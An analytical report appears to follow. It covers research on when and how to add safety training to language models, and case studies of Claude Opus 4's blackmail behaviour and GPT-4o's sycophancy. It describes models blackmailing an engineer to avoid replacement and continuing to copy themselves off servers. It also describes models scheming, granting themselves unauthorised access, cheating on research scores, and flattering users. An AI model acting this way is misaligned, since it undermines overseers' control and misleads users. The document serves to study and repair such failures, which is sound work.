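Sam and colleagues, who had all worked on safety pretraining, used the same safety text but varied when they added it. Their models also had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety text from the start, one after 20% of training and one after 60%. A fourth trained only on safe documents and never received the safety text.

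The models with a delayed start also trained only on safe documents until the safety text was added, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer trains on raw web text for months and then tries to correct the model.

The best time to start adding safety data depended on the test and on how the model generated its answers. In ordinary decoding, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. Maini and colleagues' alternative, SafeBeam, generates several continuations at once and discards the half most likely to lead to a warning tag.

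| Test | Best start with ordinary decoding | Best start with SafeBeam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Automated search for prompts that defeat refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Adding safety data early did not obviously reduce ability. Average scores on seven general tests were 37.2% for the model that started at 0%, 36.7% for the one that started at 20% and 35.6% for the one that started at 60%. The models that started earlier also answered harmless requests slightly more often under ordinary decoding.

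Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and facts. SafeBeam depends on a strong link between the tag and harmful text, which a model has more time to learn if the tags appear from the beginning. The researchers didn't test either explanation directly.

The amount of safety text also varied with the start time. It was in the training mix for 600 billion tokens in the first model, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues point out that more exposure did not consistently make a model safer, so timing seems to matter too. But the same pattern could appear if timing had no effect and a moderate amount of safety text worked best. Separating these explanations would require giving every model the same amount of safety text at different times.

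The results suggest that a developer can wait to add safety text without making its model less safe. A lab that kept a copy of its model from 60% of the way through pretraining could add the text at that point and repeat only the remaining 40%. But it would need to have used safe documents until then, so it would still have paid for some prevention.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

The web contains many stories about AI systems that lie to people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether training on them makes a model more likely to behave that way, and whether stories about good behaviour have the opposite effect. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision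 and acts well. These documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots.

In the tests, each model chose between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% of the time with them. Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate only to 31%.

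These questions were close to the training material, because the researchers had written an average of more than 2,800 good-behaviour documents for each one. They wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, and misaligned choices on those still fell from 40% to 6%. This is good evidence that the models learned more than the answers to particular questions. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools and an incentive to misbehave.

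The researchers also tried adding the documents later. One model received them only during midtraining, the last 9% of base training. Another finished midtraining without them and then trained on one billion extra tokens, half from the new documents. All the models went through the same post-training afterwards. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the main set of questions.

| When the documents arrived | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
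| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Final billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Adding the documents during midtraining alone kept about 80% of the benefit of adding them throughout when the model was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, but only about half without any such instruction. Adding them in the final billion tokens worked better than midtraining in both cases, and the paper has no clear explanation for this. Each row comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be chance.

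Documents added later in training had a larger effect on the base model, but much of the extra benefit was lost in post-training. The model that received them latest went from 0.9% before post-training to 15.2% after it, while the model that received them throughout training went only from 9.2% to 13.2%. Testing only the base models would therefore have overstated the benefit of adding the documents late.

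The documents also made the models slightly less capable. Average scores on seven general tests were two to four percentage points lower than without the documents, and the model that received them throughout had the largest drop.

### What the late repair would cost

A complete training run for *Alignment Pretraining*, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 at the paper's assumed price of $1.75 per GPU-hour. Midtraining is about a tenth of base training, so repairing the model by redoing midtraining takes about 2,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly a tenth as much as starting again.

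A fuller comparison includes the compute the developer would have needed to act at the beginning. The run covered about 554 billion tokens, including 4 billion in fine-tuning, so each billion took about 36 GPU-hours if every token required the same compute. A final stage of training on preferred answers took another 30 GPU-hours. Suppose the developer tests the finished model, discovers the misaligned choices and has to repeat post-training after any repair.

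| When the developer acts | What it has to run | GPU-hours | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5.5 billion extra tokens | About 200 | $350 |
| After testing, with an addition at the end | 1 billion extra tokens, then post-training | About 210 | $370 |
| After testing, from the start of midtraining | Midtraining and post-training | About 2,000 | $3,500 |
| After testing, from scratch | Everything | About 20,000 | $35,000 |

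The ratio of late to early cost is therefore about 1, 10 or 100, depending on which repair the developer chooses. It matches the old software figure of 100 to 1 only if the developer discards the whole run, which wasn't necessary in this experiment. The cheapest late repair also needs a tenth as much synthetic text, though the paper doesn't give the cost of generating it.

More generally, if a full run costs T and the developer goes back to a checkpoint saved when a fraction s of the work was complete, the computing cost of the repair is:

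repair = (1 − s) × T

The cost of fixing a defect depends on how far back in training the developer has to go, and they may not have to return to the point where the defect entered. In this experiment, the misaligned habits came partly from web text in the first 500 billion tokens, but a billion tokens at the end of training corrected most of them.

Each failed attempt adds the same cost. These figures also exclude staff time, repeated evaluations and launch delays, which could easily cost a company with a product to release more than the GPU-hours. The calculation applies only to defects that late training can fix, and only for as long as the fix lasts.

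### When later examples point the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed how easily later training can override a habit learned in midtraining. They invented a port where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to competing crews. Under a written Charter, the clerk must choose among qualified crews by fairness, starting with whichever has had the fewest voyages that year. The Charter doesn't mention price, whereas a clerk trying only to maximize profit would choose the cheapest crew.

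The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the Charter. After teaching it to follow instructions, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of the task. In every example, the Charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether the motive was to follow the Charter or to minimize cost. When the Charter's choice later differed from the cheapest one, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

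Then they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 examples, or 2% of the total, changed so that the clerk broke the Charter's rules by choosing the cheapest crew. The new model followed the Charter only 13% of the time. The changed examples contained 45,000 tokens by one count in the paper and 80,000 by another, so the midtraining that these examples overrode had used at least 2,000 times as many tokens.

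The habit is less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so in fine-tuning only the changed ones showed the model what to do when fairness and profit conflict, and they all favoured profit. The model's original leaning may also have contributed to the shift. When Baines and colleagues reversed the experiment, midtraining the model on profit and adding 2% Charter examples, the profitable choice fell from 92% to 46%, a smaller drop than in the original experiment.

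Real training data could easily contain such a conflict. A company might midtrain a model on documents about honesty and then reward it for answers that please customers. If even a small share of those answers are flattering but untrue, the model may learn more about the company's priorities from them than from the documents.

The change had little effect on the chat test results. Both versions of the model could answer questions about the Charter, endorsed it about equally often and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. A developer that only asked its model about its values would have missed the defect, which could be found only by having the model assign voyages.

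Midtraining also generalized only weakly to rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another test, every fine-tuning example followed the Charter, but two of its seven clauses were not required in any example. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model midtrained on unrelated text. For a smaller model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%.

Most of these results come from one training run per condition in an invented setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading labs have better methods. Still, the pattern held across several model sizes and amounts of midtraining. Changing the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than even large increases in midtraining did, so fine-tuning can cheaply damage or repair a model's behaviour.

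### When midtraining and fine-tuning agree

Midtraining worked much better when the later examples supported it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a specification, a written account of how the model should behave and why, and then fine-tuned them on conversations that followed the specification.

In a toy experiment, midtraining determined what two models learned from the same fine-tuning examples, which expressed a preference for cheeses such as cream cheese over Brie. During midtraining, one model had read a specification that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other had read one that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model favoured cheaper art and transport, while the second became more pro-American in its political opinions.

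Li and colleagues then tried a more serious test. The model works as a company's email agent, receives information that it may be replaced, and could try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification included an explanation of how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included the model's reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively.

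After 41 million tokens of midtraining, the models also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to match the results of fine-tuning alone. This is one of the few measured cases where an earlier safety measure replaced part of a later one, though both are kinds of training.

The benefit of midtraining may also disappear when the model trains on more conversations. Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions after training on the largest number of conversations with reasoning, with or without midtraining. The test was then too easy to show any remaining difference.

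### When later training is harmless

Developers usually keep training a model after it behaves well, to add new skills, and customers fine-tune it for their own purposes. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested how further training affects the models from Li and colleagues' experiment. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B, one with midtraining and fine-tuning and the other with fine-tuning alone, and trained both on ordinary questions paired with the original Qwen model's answers.

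The harmful actions came back in both models, but more slowly in the midtrained one. At its worst point, it had lost 39% of its improvement, while the other model had lost 88%. For example, if the rate of harmful actions had first fallen from 50% to 10% in both models, it would have risen back to about 26% in the midtrained model and about 45% in the other. These results come from a single run of each model, so the exact figures could easily change.

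Developers have a practical reason to train a model on ordinary questions after safety fine-tuning, even though this can weaken its safety. Fine-tuning Qwen on another model's answers had lowered its score on a difficult science test, and training it on its own answers to ordinary questions restored the score. De la Fuente and Conmy found that the order made a large difference. When they mixed Qwen's own answers into the safety fine-tuning from the start, the model kept its safety and most of its ability. When they added those answers afterwards, its ability recovered but its safety declined.

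Other models have changed less with further training. *Alignment Pretraining* trained its models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, and their rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same as after post-training. At 36 GPU-hours per billion tokens, that check would take about 26 GPU-hours for each model, so a lab could run one before every release.

The benefit of adding safety data early also seems to depend on the kind of defect. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared models that received value-related text from the first token of training with models that received it later. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model scored lower on tests of values, but the early models still scored best. Starting early gave no clear protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. The success rate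 of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%.

Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought that rate back to about 2% in every model. Researchers call this replay, and it added 5% to the later training data. Where replay works this well, repeating a little safety training at each stage may be cheaper than trying to make the effect of the initial safety training permanent. But a developer can only use replay in training it controls.

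Early training on text about well-behaved AIs also doesn't protect a model from later harmful training. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that all of its models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. The models trained on text about well-behaved AIs were no more resistant than the others.

### When later training teaches reasoning

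Leading labs now use large amounts of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through maths and programming problems. *Alignment Pretraining* did not include this stage, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) did. OpenAI researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They midtrained one on about 340 million tokens of the good-behaviour documents and another on documents about misbehaving AIs, and did not midtrain the third. All three then went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, with no further safety training.

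On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, all three had about the same average score.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the model more aware of alignment as a topic, which helped it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. If so, the particular lessons in the documents mattered less than their subject. The experiment used only one type of document and left out the safety fine-tuning that a real product would receive. Li and colleagues' results suggest that midtraining needs such fine-tuning to work well.

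Baines and colleagues saw a similar weakening when they replaced fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning. Midtraining on the Charter raised Charter-following by 34 percentage points with examples, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. In a version with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway, so it could still recall the rules even though the later training had changed how it used them.

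Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Baines and colleagues cite experiments at Anthropic in which the gains from training on documents about a model's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. It can also teach good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas they had not trained on. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Withstanding that pressure is different from lasting through further training, but the result is still evidence that safety added late need not be shallow.

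### Testing whether safety will last

Evaluating a model at release can miss the main benefit of adding safety data early. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied early exposure using music data instead of safety data. Some models saw a little of the music data during pretraining, and all of them trained on it later, after which the two groups performed about equally well. After further training on something else, the models with early exposure had often kept much more of what they had learned. Maini and colleagues found the same delayed benefit from safety pretraining when they later trained their models on mathematics.

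A lab that wants to know whether early safety text is worth paying for should test its models again after further training. It should use the kind of training it expects to do, since safe behaviour that survives training on programming may not survive contrary examples or reinforcement learning. The tests should also measure the behaviour itself, because the chat tests in the Charter experiment missed an almost complete reversal.

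How much a developer should spend on durability depends on who will train the model next. The effect of safety text added at the beginning has to last through every later stage of training, while a repair made at the end of post-training only has to withstand training after release. Durability therefore matters most for models with published weights, which others can fine-tune. If a safeguard fades after training on a few thousand harmless examples, it may be gone within a day of release.

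## Claude 4's blackmail behaviour, found in testing and repaired in training

Most of these experiments used research models, and the people running them chose in advance which behaviour to change. A company selling a model usually has to discover the defect first. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one case, in which its model Claude Opus 4 often used blackmail to avoid being replaced in a fictional test scenario. Anthropic found the problem during training, released the model in May 2025 without solving it, and released the first model with a broad fix about six months later.

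Anthropic repaired the behaviour by changing training, and the data were probably cheap to train on. Working out which data to use took months and relied on evaluation.

### The blackmail test

In the test, Claude acts as an assistant at a fictional company and can read the company's email. The emails imply that the company will soon replace Claude with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Claude's instructions are to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

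Anthropic reported the results in the Claude 4 system card, the safety document it published with the models. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values and was more capable. Earlier Claude models also blackmailed the engineer, but less often.

The testers designed the scenario to elicit blackmail, leaving Opus 4 able only to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would blackmail anyone in a real office. Anthropic later gave models from many developers similar dilemmas in a study of what it called agentic misalignment, and some of those models also took seriously harmful actions.

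Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for this kind of misbehaviour during training. Staff tested several checkpoints and spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from automated audits, one of the few figures the company has published on the effort its evaluations require.

Testing during training gave Anthropic time to deal with some of the defects it found. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that an early checkpoint schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying the model at all. Anthropic thought this was largely because the checkpoint readily obeyed harmful instructions, a problem it worked on before release. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model, but judged from similar tests that the model behaved roughly like others already on the market.

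Another defect was still largely present at release. If Opus 4 believed it had already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it would usually continue. Anthropic targeted this behaviour only "very late in training". This looks like the delayed issue effect, but the defect may have been harder to fix than the blackmail, or received less work.

The blackmail problem was also present at release, so until the repair it counts in the cost identity at h, the cost of harm. Anthropic saw little immediate danger because the model misbehaved in contrived situations and seemed unaffected in ordinary ones. Nobody has published an estimate of h for this case, and it may have been close to zero.

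### Why Claude did it

Anthropic considered two main explanations. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded this sort of behaviour, or the model might have learned it in pretraining and post-training had failed to remove it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the second explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools such as email, which had worked well enough while people mostly used Claude as a chatbot. In the blackmail test, however, Claude sends the emails itself. Kutasov and colleagues think that in such unfamiliar situations it falls back on what it learned from web text, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in such a story might.

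Several experiments fit this account. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same work, describes a scaled-down run of post-training on a smaller model. The rate of misaligned actions fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if post-training had been rewarding the behaviour. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though its safety training were partly tied to a character called Claude.

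The researchers also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chat exercises used in reinforcement learning, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were of no use for those requests, yet the models improved faster on tests of agentic misalignment. The gain was small, but the change was very cheap, and the result supports the idea that the old training had covered too narrow a range of situations.

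Although the behaviour came from pretraining, Anthropic didn't repeat that stage. It filled the gap in later training.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

The obvious fix was to train the model on examples of good behaviour in situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and could reach it unethically. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which Claude did not use the unethical method. The table gives the model's average rate of misaligned actions over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

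| Data added | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on plain refusals helped surprisingly little, given how closely they matched the tests. Results were even worse when the researchers selected responses with the preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. That model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations.

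The large improvement came from changing how Claude explained its refusals. While Claude generated the responses, the researchers gave it extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules. They removed those instructions before training. The new responses weighed the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones had often ignored the chance to misbehave. Results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 responses, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

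In the advice data, by contrast, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, suggests automating only the low-impact, reversible measures, and says the decision should involve the people responsible for running the grid. Claude doesn't have to act for itself in these conversations, but training on them lowered the rate of misaligned actions as much as training on 28 times as much data modelled on the tests. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour.

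The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to about 2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

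Anthropic hasn't published the computing cost, but it can be roughly estimated from the models in *Alignment Pretraining*, which needed about 36 GPU-hours per billion tokens. At that rate, the 3 million tokens of advice data would take one GPU six or seven minutes. If a commercial model needed 100 times as much computing per token, the advice data would take about 11 GPU-hours and the 85 million tokens about 310. At that paper's price of $1.75 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $19 and $540. These figures leave out the cost of producing the data, which required Claude to draft, review and rewrite every conversation.

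### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. With a large set of these texts, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% in the table partly because it covers blackmail alone, and these models had not been through Sonnet 4's full post-training. The two results don't show whether documents work better than advice.

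Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, with narration about how the AI character handles criticism or sets boundaries. Adding about 12,000 of the stories, none of which had anything to do with blackmail, to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters, or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work.

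Training of this kind could teach a model to recite its rules without following them, as happened in the experiment with the port clerk's Charter. Here, models that knew the constitution better tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than the wording. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Anthropic still saw this gap in Opus 4.5.

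### What lasted through reinforcement learning

To see whether these gains would last, the researchers put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three had also been trained on the constitution documents, and two of those on extra examples of safe or value-related answers. The versions that started out better aligned continued to score better throughout, on both the agentic misalignment tests and the wider assessment.

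This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning itself aimed to make the models harmless. Reinforcement learning that rewards success at programming or mathematics might have undone the gains; OpenAI found that the effects of its midtraining tended to disappear after training in reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

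Anthropic used the new methods in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and none of those models blackmailed anyone in the test. This provides some evidence about full-scale training, but Anthropic improved other parts of the training at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

### The cost of training on the test

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, released in the autumn of 2025, also scored at or near zero for blackmail. They are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. In scenarios unlike the test, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 did, so the blackmail score alone would not have shown that the narrow repair was less effective than the broad one.

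Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, calls this problem "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Developers test a model in a few situations to judge how it will behave in thousands of others. If they train it on those few, its score improves whether or not it behaves any better in the rest, so they can no longer use the test to find out.

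The loss can be expensive. In the invented example, the model had ten defects and evaluation caught seven. Suppose that training on the tests hides two of those seven without removing them. The developer saves two repairs at $0.5 million each and reports a safer model, but the two hidden defects do $4 million of harm each. The total cost rises from $20.5 million to $27.5 million, and the test results don't show the increase.

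Training directly on the problem is sometimes fine. Anthropic does it for simple faults, such as a model refusing too many harmless requests of a particular kind, because the test examples are more or less the whole problem. But Anthropic regarded blackmail as a symptom of something broader.

For broader problems, Anthropic now uses three separate sets of situations. Its audits and monitoring of real use serve as the final test, and researchers don't train on them or adjust repairs to score better on them. When researchers find a problem in an audit, they build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it and test repairs on that. The training data come from a third set of situations, unlike either of the others. The separation isn't perfect, since audit results still influence what researchers decide to fix. Anthropic also acknowledges that repeated adjustment against an evaluation can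 lead to overfitting even without direct training on it.

Publishing a test also makes it less useful. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its study of agentic misalignment, so the study couldn't have been in their pretraining data. It may be in the data for later models, and a model that recognises a test may behave better. A perfect blackmail score is therefore weaker evidence for a model trained in 2026 than it would have been for Sonnet 4. The score also covers only one kind of misconduct. In a 2026 follow-up to its original study, Anthropic described AI agents that, in simulated workplaces, altered records or hid a change to code.

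### Six months and an unknown bill

Anthropic first reported the blackmail in May 2025, some time after finding it. Opus 4.5, the first model with a broad repair, was released in November 2025, at least six months after the discovery. The only figure Anthropic gives for the work is that the repairs "took several months to develop". Some of the six months would have gone into building a new model anyway.

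Anthropic hasn't said how many people worked on the problem, how much computing their experiments used, how many datasets they discarded, or whether the work delayed a release. All this probably cost much more than the final training. Four researchers working for three months, for example, would be a year of skilled labour, compared with perhaps $19 of chip time to train on the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues call trying out many versions of a dataset one of the most important parts of the work, and each version had to be generated, used for training and tested.

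This defect was expensive to diagnose and took many attempts to repair, though each attempt was fairly cheap because the researchers could fine-tune an existing model. Finding it earlier would not have reduced any of these costs much. The advice data, for instance, would have cost about the same to make and use before Claude 4's release as afterwards. A later discovery would mainly have left the defect in a released model for longer.

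The work needed to diagnose a defect also affects whether a company repairs it. Anthropic says it has deliberately left some defects unrepaired, including a tendency towards whistleblowing, because it hasn't done the analysis needed for a repair it would trust.

Some of this work may be getting cheaper. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Anthropic describes having Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 repairs in 60 hours. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's safety scores and a perfect result. Anthropic's full procedure, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%. If the checkpoint had scored 40 out of 100, the repaired version would have scored 79 and the released model about 83.

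Nobody tested whether the cheap repair would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Using an automated researcher that works towards a score also makes it more likely that the score will improve without the behaviour it is meant to measure. In related experiments on ten kinds of misbehaviour, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts, or 2.4%. However, the researcher's best methods in those experiments also worked on benchmarks that Anthropic had kept hidden from it.

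### Evaluation as the source of training targets

Kutasov and colleagues showed that alignment training can carry over to very different situations, but this doesn't seem to be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In the team's experience, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team now puts more of its time into tracing the causes of misbehaviour, after incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

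The two accounts are compatible. In the 2025 repair, the most natural training data generalised badly even to near-identical scenarios, and the researchers found better data only by comparing many alternatives. The December 2026 statement is broader and more recent, and draws on experience with much more capable models. It is a reason to doubt that the advice data, or any other single method, will fix defects that nobody has looked for.

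Anthropic trained Mythos Preview after adopting the new methods, but still found early versions giving themselves access they shouldn't have had and taking destructive shortcuts. Staff found the most worrying cases, which the evaluation suite had not produced, when they tried the model in their own work. Anthropic again blamed the behaviour at least partly on gaps in its training, and added exercises that penalise it.

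In both cases, Anthropic improved its training after watching a model misbehave. For the blackmail problem, researchers also used evaluation to choose between explanations and rank the candidate repairs, and they learned only from the wider assessment that the advice data had done more than lower a score. A company that cut these tests to fund more safety training might well have trained on 30 million tokens of refusals without being able to tell how little they achieved.

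The case also partly supports building safety in. Once Anthropic had a working repair, it could include it in every later model's training at little extra cost, without waiting for each model to fail. It might also have avoided the defect in Claude 4, since it knew that customers would use the model with tools and could have included tools in its safety training. That would have been a sensible precaution, but adding tools to the chat exercises brought only a small improvement when the researchers tried it. The advice data worked far better, but Anthropic had no particular reason to think of using them before the tests.

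## GPT-4o's sycophancy, found after release

OpenAI's best-known defect reached the public, unlike Claude's blackmail, which Anthropic saw only in a fictional test and which is not known to have harmed anyone. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

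The largest ratios in the software literature are for defects found after delivery, a period that the records of the 171 projects don't cover. The immediate repair to GPT-4o was quick and probably cheap. The harm is much harder to measure, partly because the model was already somewhat sycophantic before the update.

### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, first a short apology, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which supplies most of the dates below. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a progress report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on 29 April.

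| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | Began sending the update to users |
| Friday 25 April | Finished sending it |
| Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished restoring it for free users, with paying users to follow |

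The update was therefore live for about five days, including the rollback. OpenAI could have reverted the update faster, but it spread the rollback over 24 hours to keep the service stable.

Users exposed the problem almost at once by posting ChatGPT's replies. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Some replies were more worrying. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT wrote some celebrating it.

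### Why the model began to flatter

The sycophancy came from post-training. OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately, then combines the promising ones into a single update. This time the changes included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

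An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- honest answer: 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favors flattery once w exceeds one third. Two changes that each raised w by 0.2 would be harmless separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it actually used.

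The way OpenAI chose among candidate models probably added to the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day. If people like flattery, choosing a model by these tests favours flattery a second time, after training has already rewarded it.

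### Good test scores and uneasy testers

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems.

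OpenAI says some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B tests liked it.

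According to OpenAI, its tests missed the defect. If the newspaper's account is right, evaluation found the defect and the company released the model anyway, so a larger testing budget might have changed nothing.

### A cheap rollback and a slower repair

OpenAI still had the previous version, released in late March, so it didn't need to train anything to undo the update. If it had heeded the testers, it would have kept serving that version. Finding the defect after release therefore added a few days of urgent work, including a meeting of several teams to find the cause. OpenAI hasn't published the cost of this work, but it must have been small compared with the cost of running ChatGPT.

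Undoing an update is cheap only if the older version is good enough to use, and the rollback did not remove GPT-4o's sycophancy. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the restored March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

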